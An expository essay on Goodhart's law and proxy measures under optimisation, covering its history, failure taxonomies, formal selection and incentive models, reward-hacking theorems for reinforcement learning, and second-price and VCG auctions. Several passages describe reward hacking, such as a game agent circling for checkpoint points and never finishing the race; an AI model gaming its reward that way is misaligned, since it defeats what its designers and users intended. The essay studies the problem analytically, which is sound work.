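# Proxy measures that held up under intense optimisation

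## What would count as a measure that resisted gaming?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. Writers on schools, hospitals, policing, central banking and machine learning all quote it, and they mostly describe failures. A smaller group of measures has long been tied to large rewards and still seems to work. Whether these are real exceptions depends on how one defines an exception and which version of the law one means.

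A school that wants its pupils to learn arithmetic can't observe learning directly, so it sets a test and counts the correct answers. Learning is the goal, which is what the designer of the measure cares about. The score is the proxy, which the school measures and rewards in place of the goal. In symbols, M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy caused by everything else that affects a score, such as a lucky guess, a headache, practice with the format or a look at the questions the night before. When little depends on the scores, ξ is mostly noise and the high scorers mostly do know more arithmetic. If teachers' pay depends on the scores, teachers have a reason to increase ξ. Optimisation pressure is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise M, and gaming is raising M in ways that don't improve G.

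### Three versions of the law

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks started setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper as the first to mention the law.

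This claim is narrower than the version now in circulation. It concerns what happens when an authority uses a correlation seen in past data to steer an economy, and it is qualified by "tend to". Goodhart describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and says he is somewhat surprised that people took it seriously. The entry also makes a point missing from the slogan, which is that authorities want to be seen hitting the targets they set and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the number. The operator, meaning whoever runs the scheme and applies its rules, can therefore be part of the problem.

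The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version drops the central bank context and the words "tend to". Taken literally, it covers every measure that anyone has ever aimed at, so one clear exception would refute it, though not Goodhart's original sentence.

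The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point before either of them. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), presented in an earlier version in Hungary in May 1974, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it attracts and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of its examples, outside contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, clearly separates two ideas that the slogan combines: Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, and Goodhart at an inference that stops working when the rules change.

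Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, find that economists and students of public administration began using the term "gaming" only in the early 2000s. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. They call this gaming rather than fabrication because the nail is real and no rule forbids it. The distinction matters less for judging whether a measure has survived, because a school can learn as little about arithmetic from a coached test score as from a forged one.

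People have been looking for exceptions to Campbell's law for about as long as it has existed. In a seldom-quoted passage of his paper, Campbell names two American statistics, the census and the cost-of-living index, that "seem relatively immune to distortion", and he urges social scientists to study how the institutions behind them work.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the standard classification. It defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and sorts these effects into four types.

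Regressional failure comes from selection alone. A school that selects its top scorers selects partly for knowledge of arithmetic and partly for luck on the day. If knowledge and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from pupil to pupil, then pupils who score 20 points above the average are, on average, only 10 points above it in knowledge, and the other 10 points are luck. Extremal failure happens when the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads low above its design limit is a good guide to storm damage only until winds exceed that limit. Causal failure happens when the person using the measure intervenes and so changes the relationship, as when someone sites a wind farm using a map of wind speeds and the turbines then slow the wind.

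Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. The usual story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. This type of failure is the closest to gaming in the ordinary sense, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an adversary often works by deliberately causing one of the other failures, for instance by pushing a proxy into the range where it is inaccurate.

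They also hold that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law at all. If ordinary regressional error counted as failure, no imperfect measure could ever pass. But in the example above, the pupil with the higher score still probably knows more, even though the link between score and knowledge is looser than it looks. "Held up" therefore has to mean that the relationship survives under pressure, with some error left in it.

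### What an exception has to show

A serious counterexample has to meet four conditions. The proxy and the goal must be distinct, so that one could in principle change without the other. The stakes must be high. Capable optimisers must have spent years trying to improve their scores on the proxy. Despite this, the proxy must still track the goal.

The demand for years of pressure is there because early results mislead. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a university department that decides to maximise its publication count. At first research improves. Later the staff flood the journals with variations on the same paper, and the count goes on rising while the research gets worse. An evaluator who stopped after the first phase would have called the measure a success. (Theorists have built formal models of this rise and fall; how many real proxies those models cover is a question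 of its own.)

The last condition is the hardest to check, because the evidence that a proxy still tracks its goal cannot come from the proxy itself. Campbell describes police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the figure by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case, and outsiders had trouble catching this because there was no independent record of complaints. Outsiders who see only the measure cannot distinguish undetected gaming from resistance to gaming. A convincing case therefore needs a separate way to assess the goal, such as a laboratory experiment in which the researcher knows the true values, or later events that show who was right.

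A measure may also have a clean record because no one has tried to game it. In Campbell's Chicago, there were elaborate precautions around the vote count and very few around the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell attributed this to the fact that votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He calls the census one of two relatively immune statistics, but its good reputation was mostly evidence of low stakes, so it is a poor exception to his law.

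A measure that people tried and failed to game is much better evidence than one nobody tried to game. The record should show who made the attempts, what resources they had, and how much money and effort they spent.

Some measures failed when people gamed them, and an operator then repaired them. These cases are common and hard to score. A repair counts only if it withstands further gaming, and many do not. During the Vietnam War the American military replaced its inflated estimates of enemy losses with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, which was meant to be conservative and easy to verify. Commanders then began to judge units by the count, and, according to Campbell, having bodies to count became a military goal in itself, with the massacre at My Lai among the consequences. Hood and Piotrowska reach a similar but milder conclusion about British budgets, where new spending categories,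 created partly to limit gaming, gave officials new boundaries to blur. When a repair does hold, much of the credit belongs to the operator who keeps watching and changing the rules. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't mean the operator has found a formula that nobody can profitably game.

### Four candidates, and whether they are proxies at all

Four kinds of measure plausibly resist gaming. In a truthful auction, the rules make it best for bidders to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, so a bid is a proxy for private value. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe, so the stated probability is a proxy for belief. The market price of a fungible good, one whose units are interchangeable, like barrels of a single grade of oil, is a proxy for scarcity. The result of a contest that anyone can check, such as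 a race, a chess match or a computer-verified proof, is a proxy for skill or truth.

A sceptic can object that the measures on this list survive only because they are not proxies. On this view, each one is the thing its designer wanted, so ξ is zero by definition and Goodhart's law never applied.

The goal has to be fixed first, and independently of the proxy. If it can be redefined as whatever the proxy measures, then no proxy has ever failed. The Texarkana contractors used this defence when they were caught teaching the test, replying that the agreed goal was, by definition, higher scores on that test. Campbell reports that people generally thought it a scandal all the same.

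Given these goals, three of the four families have a gap that someone could exploit. A bid can be lower than the bidder's private value. A company that thinks a licence is worth 80 million has good reason to bid 60 if the winner has to pay its own bid. A stated probability can differ from what the forecaster believes, since someone who privately puts the chance of rain at 70% can announce 95% to sound decisive. A price can rise without any change in scarcity, since a trader with enough money can push up the price of oil on a day when every well is pumping as usual. In each case somebody has a motive to widen the gap, so if it stays small, something in the rules or the surroundings is keeping it small, and that needs explaining.

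Some contests measure their goal directly. If the purpose of a 100-metre race is to find out who runs 100 metres fastest that afternoon, the stopwatch measures exactly that, apart from its own error. In this case, the fact that race times have "resisted gaming" is not evidence about Goodhart's law. But if a sports federation wants to find the best undrugged athlete, race times are only a proxy, because a banned substance can improve an athlete's time without improving what the federation cares about.

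A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the goals in these four families are modest. An item's value to one bidder is a far narrower thing to measure than a good education. Manheim notes that people variously expect education to produce satisfied lives, employable adults, curious minds and informed citizens, over decades and with conflicts among those aims. A bid can also match a private value perfectly in an auction that should never have taken place. So even complete success in one of these families would show that a proxy can track a nearby, well-defined goal under pressure, but not how often the goals that matter most to people can be brought that close to a proxy.

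## Does theory say that every proxy must fail under enough pressure?

Nobody has proved that every proxy fails when people optimise it hard enough. Economists and computer scientists have proved several narrower results, each showing that proxies fail under stated conditions, so a proxy that lasts must violate at least one condition of each result. The informal argument that failure is inevitable is broader than any of these theorems and rests on counting.

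A pupil can raise a test score by learning arithmetic. Pupils and teachers can also raise it by drilling the question format, memorising a leaked paper, sending a stronger classmate to sit the test, keeping weak pupils at home that day or correcting the answer sheets afterwards. Someone who tries only a few methods may well settle on learning, but a determined searcher will try them all and choose whichever raises the score with the least effort. Since most of the methods do nothing to teach arithmetic, the chosen one probably won't either.

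*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes this case for general-purpose AI systems. Developers train a model on a finite sample of situations, and far more models fit that sample than behave ideally in the wider world. The developers' intentions are also too vague and context-dependent to write down in full. Any training formula therefore leaves many things out, and the model's behaviour can depart further from those intentions in every respect the formula doesn't constrain. Under pressure, training gives up large amounts of what the formula omits for tiny gains in what it includes. In a boat-racing game, for example, a trained agent circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The paper adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formula for the true goal. It concludes that harmful over-optimisation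 is a plausible default for such systems, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early.

The weak step is inferring that failure is likely because there are many routes to it. A searcher doesn't choose among those routes at random. Even a thousand ways of cheating will attract nobody if each takes more effort than honest work, while a single easy one can ruin an otherwise sound measure. So the number of routes matters less than how far the best of them can push the discrepancy, and with how much effort. If nobody can measure the discrepancy, nobody can show that it is of the dangerous kind either. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results they build on cover only specific distributions. Their argument supports being cautious about proxies better than it supports predicting that they will fail.

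### Selecting for high scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalised the question about the size of the discrepancy. Their model applies the relation M = G + ξ to a very large pool of candidates, such as pupils, business plans or trained models, each with its own values of G and ξ. Optimising the proxy means keeping only the candidates whose M exceeds a threshold m, and more pressure means a higher m. The model does not specify how the search works, so it applies to both an admissions office and a training algorithm.

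The value of G among the survivors depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a light tail, with nobody three times as tall as the average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, with some people many thousands of times richer than the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that a proxy is more likely to fail when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguished four outcomes without assuming that G and ξ are independent.

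| Outcome | As the threshold m rises | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | M and G stay positively correlated, and the expected goal climbs to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still climbs to its maximum | Goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
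| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is low |

The benign case is the least intuitive. Suppose G and ξ follow bell curves centred on zero, with Var(G) = 4, Var(ξ) = 1 and no covariance. For survivors above a high threshold m, the formulas of Majka and El-Mhamdi give an expected goal of 0.8m and a correlation between M and G of roughly 4.5/m. At m = 20, the average goal is about 16 and the correlation is about 0.22. At m = 40, they are about 32 and 0.11. The correlation in the whole pool is 0.89.

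The goal does well because extreme values on a bell curve are so improbable that a total of 20 nearly always comes from two less extreme parts, about 16 from G and 4 from ξ. The correlation falls because almost everyone who clears a threshold of 20 clears it narrowly. Their scores typically differ by about a quarter of a point while their values of G still differ by about 0.9, so the scores can't reveal much about G within this group. An employer who hires only people with very high test scores might find that the scores barely predict performance among those hired, and scrap the test even though it had picked an excellent group.

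This no longer holds when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. If G stays the same but ξ exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x², the chance that ξ alone exceeds 20 is one in 400. The chance that G alone does, which would put it ten standard deviations above its mean, is less than one in 10²². A candidate who clears the threshold has therefore almost certainly done so because of an extreme ξ, and its G is likely to be ordinary. Raising m further selects for even larger values of ξ, and the expected goal drifts back to the average of the whole pool, so selection neither improves nor harms it.

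Dependence between G and ξ can cause damage. In the bell-curve case with covariance c, the expected goal grows as m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is Var(G) and b is Var(ξ). With a = 4 and b = 1, a covariance of +1 lowers the slope from 0.8 to about 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. Negative covariance helps because a candidate with a high G then tends to lose points through ξ, so it needs more G to reach the threshold.

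That benefit depends on the goal varying more than the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume this, and their conclusion that dependence doesn't change the outcome for light tails also requires it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same formula gives a slope of −0.25, so even without a heavy tail, each extra point on the proxy comes with an expected loss of a quarter of a point on the goal. A school would look like this if cramming produced most of the variation in scores and took time away from learning.

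Their own example of strong failure does use one. G averages 1 and can't go below zero, and the lower a candidate's G, the larger its ξ is likely to be. In one version, the average G of candidates that pass a threshold m shrinks as 1/m², so at a threshold of 20 it is about 0.0025. In this family, a lighter tail makes G fall faster, because a very large ξ is then even stronger evidence of a very small G. The rule of thumb that heavy tails are dangerous and light tails are safe can therefore mislead when G and ξ depend on each other. How often real proxies have heavy-tailed discrepancies is an open question, which Majka and El-Mhamdi leave for future work.

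### Choosing where to put effort

The selection model assumes a fixed set of candidates for the optimiser to sort, but teachers and traders decide what to do after they have seen the rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The economist George Baker studied a closely related problem in a 1992 article, and in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) he described performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. A version that leaves out risk fits in a few lines.

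The list a = (a₁, a₂, …) records how much effort a worker puts into each action. The list f records how much a unit of effort on each action adds to the goal, and g records how much it adds to the measure. The worker creates value f·a, the sum of each effort times its contribution to the goal, and scores g·a on the measure. Effort costs the worker ½|a|², so each further unit of the same action is harder than the last. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of b per point on the measure.

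The worker maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|², and the answer is a = bg. Nothing about f enters the decision. The surplus, meaning the value created minus the cost of the effort, is

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

The salary only divides this surplus between employer and worker. As b rises from zero, the surplus climbs, peaks at b = f·g/|g|² and then falls. At the peak it equals ½(f·g)²/|g|². Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, the best achievable surplus is

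½|f|²cos²θ.

A perfect measure points in the same direction as f and yields ½|f|². Any other measure delivers the fraction cos²θ of that.

Suppose a school values arithmetic drill and open-ended teaching equally, so f = (1, 1), but its test measures only drill, so g = (1, 0). The angle θ between f and g is 45 degrees, so cos²θ is ½. At the best bonus rate, which is 1, the teacher puts one unit of effort into drill and none into open-ended teaching. The surplus is ½, compared with 1 under a perfect measure, but the school is still better off than with no effort at all.

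The outcome is worse when the measure rewards an action of no value. Let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), where the second action is coaching pupils on leaked answers, which raises the score twice as much per unit of effort as teaching. Now cos²θ is one fifth, the best bonus rate is 0.2 and the best surplus is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a perfect measure. At a bonus rate of 1, the teacher does one unit of teaching and two of coaching. The teaching is worth 1 and the effort costs 2.5, so the surplus is −1.5. Any rate above 0.4 leaves the two parties together worse off than no bonus. Learning still rises with the bonus in this model, and the harm is the cost of the effort.

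Each cheat that people discover adds an entry to g with no matching entry in f, which widens the angle. This expresses the counting argument in a form one can calculate with, and the result is a fraction rather than the slogan's "good measure" or "bad measure".

In the first school, the best bonus rate was 1 even though half the job went unmeasured, because drill and open-ended teaching had separate costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study tasks that compete for the same attention. Let k, between 0 and 1, be the amount by which an extra unit of drill raises the cost of an extra unit of open-ended teaching. If the test has no random error, and teachers would do some open-ended teaching without extra pay, the best bonus rate in their formula is 1 − k. The bonus should therefore be weaker when the tasks compete more, and it approaches zero as k approaches 1.

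Their starkest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that an hour on either part takes the builder the same effort, and that builders will willingly work up to a point for a flat fee. Suppose that point is eight hours a day, and the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each part. Under a flat fee, the builder has no reason to favour either part and will follow the owner's wishes, so four hours on each gives a value of 4. If the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, the builder spends all the hours on speed and the value falls to zero. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

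Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that weak incentives, or none, can be best when much of what matters goes unmeasured, and they offer this as one reason so many jobs pay a fixed wage. In fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also gains or loses with the long-run value of the restaurant, so a strong reward for today's sales is less likely to make them neglect maintenance or customer loyalty. This is consistent with the theory, though chains may have other reasons for paying managers a salary.

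The argument for weak incentives applies only when people do useful work without a bonus and an unmeasured task competes with the measured one. It fails if the measure captures everything the designer cares about.

### When can two reward functions never conflict?

A stricter question is whether a proxy can be completely safe, meaning that improving it never harms the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) answered this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect points. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns points to each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the average total it earns, usually with later points counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the value under one and lowers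 it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

Over the set of all policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. (The abstract mentions only a constant function, but the theorem covers both cases.) A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a fixed uphill direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different uphill directions, some step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies with room to move a little in every direction contains such a step. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that almost never act at random both have that room, so the theorem applies to them as well.

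The result is the opposite for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function there is a second one that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently, but never reverses the order of any two. Their proof gradually rotates the direction in which reward increases until two policies tie, and stops before any pair switches order.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because ignoring the kitchen lowers the total by at most one point, which is never enough to reverse a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

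Even the safe proxy stops being safe once randomised policies are allowed, because the finite set of policies becomes infinite. Suppose the robot may also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. This policy earns half a point on average on the two-room proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing. The owner, however, gets half a point on average from the coin toss and a full point from the clean kitchen, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

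*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem for finite sets, adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. A non-constant reward function can increase in only one of two directions along a line, so two such functions either agree on every comparison or disagree on every one. The paper also gives a different proof of the impossibility result and extends it to errors in a simulator. When a planner relies on an imperfect model of the world, it almost always ranks some pair of plans in the wrong order.

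These results are strong because the definition is strict. Two reward functions count as hackable if they conflict on a single pair among infinitely many policies, even if the loss is minute or no search would ever find the pair. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would overlook such a feat. They state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out a proxy that differs from the goal and is safe by design against every possible change of behaviour.

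At the other extreme, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This is a useful guarantee against doing worse than the reference, but it doesn't cover any other policy.

### What the theorems hold fixed

The tail results assume that each candidate's discrepancy, ξ, is fixed before the search begins and that nobody reacts to the search. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered only settings without malicious or adversarial players. People who want a high score can invent new discrepancies, which makes the problem worse than the model allows for. A designer can also remove existing ones. In the example with leaked answers, g was (1, 2) and the best surplus was 0.1. If an audit deducts two points for every unit of coaching,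 g becomes (1, 0), the angle falls to zero and the surplus returns to 0.5, less the cost of the audit.

A designer who can't remove the discrepancy between a proxy and its goal may be able to cap it. Suppose no method can push a score more than D points above or below the true value of the goal. The candidate with the highest score is then at most 2D points worse on the goal than the best candidate in the pool, because its own score may be D points too high and the best candidate's score may be D points too low. This holds for any distribution and any amount of searching. If D is 5 on a 100-point test, the loss is at most 10 points. If somebody enforces the cap, a proxy can therefore be hackable in the strict sense and still be harmless in practice.

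*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a similar guarantee for simulators. If the simulator's probabilities for what follows an action are never off by more than 0.001, and the planner looks about 10 steps ahead and can earn at most one point per step, then the simulator can't score one plan more than about 0.1 points above another that is actually better by more than about 0.1 points, out of a possible 10. For a planner looking 100 steps ahead, the same simple bound loosens to 10 points out of 100, because errors can compound over more steps.

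The other assumption is that the search is unrestricted. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit the available policies, limit optimisation, or give up optimising reward functions altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar position from economics, where employers restrict what staff may do on company time, most tightly when the employer can't measure the main job well. They also suggest separating easily measured tasks from other tasks and assigning them to different people. A school could pay one teacher partly by results for basic skills and give another a fixed salary for teaching everything the test misses. The first teacher couldn't then raise their bonus by neglecting untested work, because that work would be the second teacher's job.

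## Why do some auctions reward honest bids, and what breaks them?

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This rule makes the auction truthful, meaning that no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than their private value, so the operator doesn't need to check that bids are honest. The proof takes a few lines and holds however clever or determined the bidders are. It assumes that each bidder acts alone and that the operator follows the rules, and most of the trouble with these auctions starts when one of those assumptions fails.

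### The second-price rule

Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a company and the highest rival bid is 80. Any bid above 80 wins the licence at a price of 80, so the company gains 20 whether it bids 81, 100 or 500. Any bid below 80 loses and gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is instead 110, a bid below 110 loses and costs nothing, while a bid above 110 wins at a price of 110, which is 10 more than the licence is worth.

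| The company's bid | Gain if the top rival bid is 80 | Gain if the top rival bid is 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 (honest) | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | −10 |

For the general case, let v be the company's value, b its bid and p the highest rival bid. The company gains v − p if b is above p, and nothing if b is below p. Its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. It wants to win when p is below v and lose when p is above v, and bidding b = v achieves both. A lower bid changes the result only when p lies between b and v, and the company then misses a gain of v − p. A higher bid changes the result only when p lies between v and b, and the company then loses p − v. If p equals v, winning and losing are worth the same.

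The argument holds however the rivals chose their bids. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other, whatever the others do. However much a bidder spends on predicting rival bids, it has no reason to depart from an honest bid. Sometimes, though, another bid does just as well. In the last column of the table, bids of 70 and 100 give the same result, so a bidder who is going to lose anyway is no worse off for bidding carelessly.

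The proof also requires bidders to know what the item is worth to them. When oil companies compete for a tract, their geologists all estimate the same unknown reserves, and low bids from rivals suggest that the tract holds less oil. A company then has reason to bid below its own estimate, even under the second-price rule.

Under the more familiar first-price rule, winners pay their own bids. An honest bid of 100 gains nothing even if it wins, so the company has to bid less, and how much less depends on its rivals. Suppose it has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. A bid of b, up to 50, wins with probability b/50 and gains 100 − b if it wins, so the expected gain is b(100 − b)/50. This rises until b = 50, so the company does best to bid 50. A company with a value of 60 would do best to bid 30. If two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each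 bids half its value, neither can gain by changing its bid. With ten such bidders, each bids 90% of its value.

A first-price bid is therefore a biased proxy for private value, and to correct the bias an analyst has to know how many bidders there were and what they believed about one another. The more honest second-price format earns the seller just as much on average, at least in this simple setting. With two bidders, the higher value averages about 67 and the lower about 33. A first-price auction brings in half the higher value and a second-price auction brings in the lower value, so both raise about 33 on average.

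### Paying for the harm done to others

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s, and economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. It covers sales of many items at once, including items that bidders want in combination. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the amount by which its participation reduces the total value the others receive. With one licence and bids of 100 and 80, the loser would have received 80 without the winner and now receives nothing, so the winner pays 80, as in the second-price auction.

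The reason to bid honestly also carries over. A bidder's gain equals its own value plus the others' reported values in the chosen allocation, minus the total reported value the others would have received without that bidder. The bidder can't influence that last term. The operator maximises the rest if the bidder reports its value truthfully, so a false report can't lead to a better allocation for the bidder and often leads to a worse one.

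Few sellers use the rule, and Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom explained why in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006). Their main examples resemble this sale of two licences. Company A values the pair at 2 million but has no use for one alone. Companies B and C each want one licence and value it at 0.5 million. If everyone bids honestly, A wins, because 2 is more than 0.5 + 0.5, and it pays 1 million, the total value B and C lose by not getting the licences.

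| Bids by B and C (millions) | Who wins | Payments | Gain to B | Gain to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (honest) | A | A pays 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | B and C | B pays 1.5, C pays 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 2 | B and C | Both pay 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, B pays nothing because its presence seems to harm nobody. Without B, the other bidders' reported value could total at most 2 million, whether A won the pair or C won one licence. With B there, C's licence still accounts for 2 million. The same calculation applies to C, so C also pays nothing. The seller gives away two licences for which A would have paid 1 million, to companies that value them half as much as A does.

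This doesn't contradict the proof, which only rules out gains from one bidder lying alone. In the middle row, B exaggerates alone and loses a million. Worse, the scheme needs no enforcement. Once C has bid 2 million, B can bid any positive amount and still win for nothing, so neither has a reason to back out, which makes this cartel harder to break up than most.

B and C could also be the same company. Suppose one company values each licence at 0.5 million and the pair at 1 million. If it bids under its own name, it loses to A. If it registers two subsidiaries and has each bid 2 million for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing. The operator of an online sale may find it hard to tell that two accounts have the same owner.

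If B and C really do value a licence at 2 million each, their honest bids should win, but they still pay nothing. Without C, A and B would tie and the winner would pay 2 million, so adding C cuts the seller's revenue from 2 million to zero. Ausubel and Milgrom traced these problems to items that are worth more together than apart, as the two licences are to A. When every bidder regards the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, losing bidders can't profit by exaggerating their bids together, and a single bidder can't profit by bidding under false names.

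Bidders can collude in a second-price auction even in the simplest case, with one licence worth 100 to one bidder and 80 to the other. If the weaker bidder agrees to stay out and there is no minimum price, the stronger one still bids 100 but pays nothing, which saves 80 for the two to share. The weaker bidder has no reason to break the deal, because to win it would have to pay 100 for a licence it values at 80. In a first-price auction, the stronger bidder would have to bid low to benefit, say 5, and the weaker one could break the deal and win by bidding 6. The second-price rule therefore makes this kind of collusion easier to sustain. The winner still bids honestly and the licence still goes to the company that values it most, but the price no longer reflects what the licence is worth to the loser.

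### An operator with a reason to lie

A sealed second-price auction also has a weakness on the seller's side. If the top two bids are 100 and 80, the operator can tell the winner that the second bid was 99. The winner never sees the other bids, so the extra 19 is hard to contest. Bidders who suspect this will treat the auction as a first-price one and lower their bids. Bids can therefore stop reflecting how much bidders value the item even when the operator is honest, if bidders don't trust the operator.

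Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li made this precise in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020). They call an auction credible if the operator never gains from a departure from the rules that no single bidder could detect. In their model, bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution, only winners pay, and the operator wants as much revenue as possible. An auction that achieves this can have at most two of three properties:

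- it is static, meaning that everyone submits one sealed bid
- honest bidding is a dominant strategy
- it is credible

The sealed second-price auction is static and rewards honesty, but it isn't credible. The first-price auction is static and credible, because winners know their own bids and would notice if they were charged anything else, but it doesn't reward honesty. An ascending auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, rewards honesty and is credible, but it takes time and requires bidders to stay in touch with the operator.

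The ascending auction is credible even though the operator can invent bids there too, because doing so risks losing the sale. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the item is worthless to the seller, so the best minimum price is 50. If the second-last bidder drops out at 80, the operator knows only that the last bidder's value lies between 80 and 100. Stopping there earns 80 for certain. Inventing a competitor until the price reaches 90 drives the last bidder away half the time, so the expected revenue is only 45. The operator of a sealed auction doesn't run this risk, because the winner has already written down how much it would pay.

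This protection depends on the operator not knowing where the last bidder will stop. An auction house that has dealt with a collector for decades, or an exchange that has recorded millions of an advertiser's bids, may have a good idea. An invented bid could then be profitable in an ascending auction as well.

### When people misreport against their own interest

People don't always recognise when honest bidding is a dominant strategy. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) reports laboratory experiments comparing a sealed second-price auction with one in which a clock displayed a rising price and each participant chose when to drop out. The two formats are close to equivalent in theory, since a bidder should write down their value in the sealed format and stay until the price reaches it in the clock format. But participants followed the dominant strategy more often with the clock.

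Li's explanation is that the two formats require different amounts of reasoning. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a participant and the clock stands at 60. Quitting gains nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at 100 can't lose money and may gain some. The worst result of staying is therefore no worse than the best result of quitting, and the participant can see this without thinking about anyone else. In the sealed format, an honest bid of 100 might gain nothing, and a bid of 90 might gain a lot if the rivals bid low. To see that 100 is still the better bid, the participant has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids, as the proof does.

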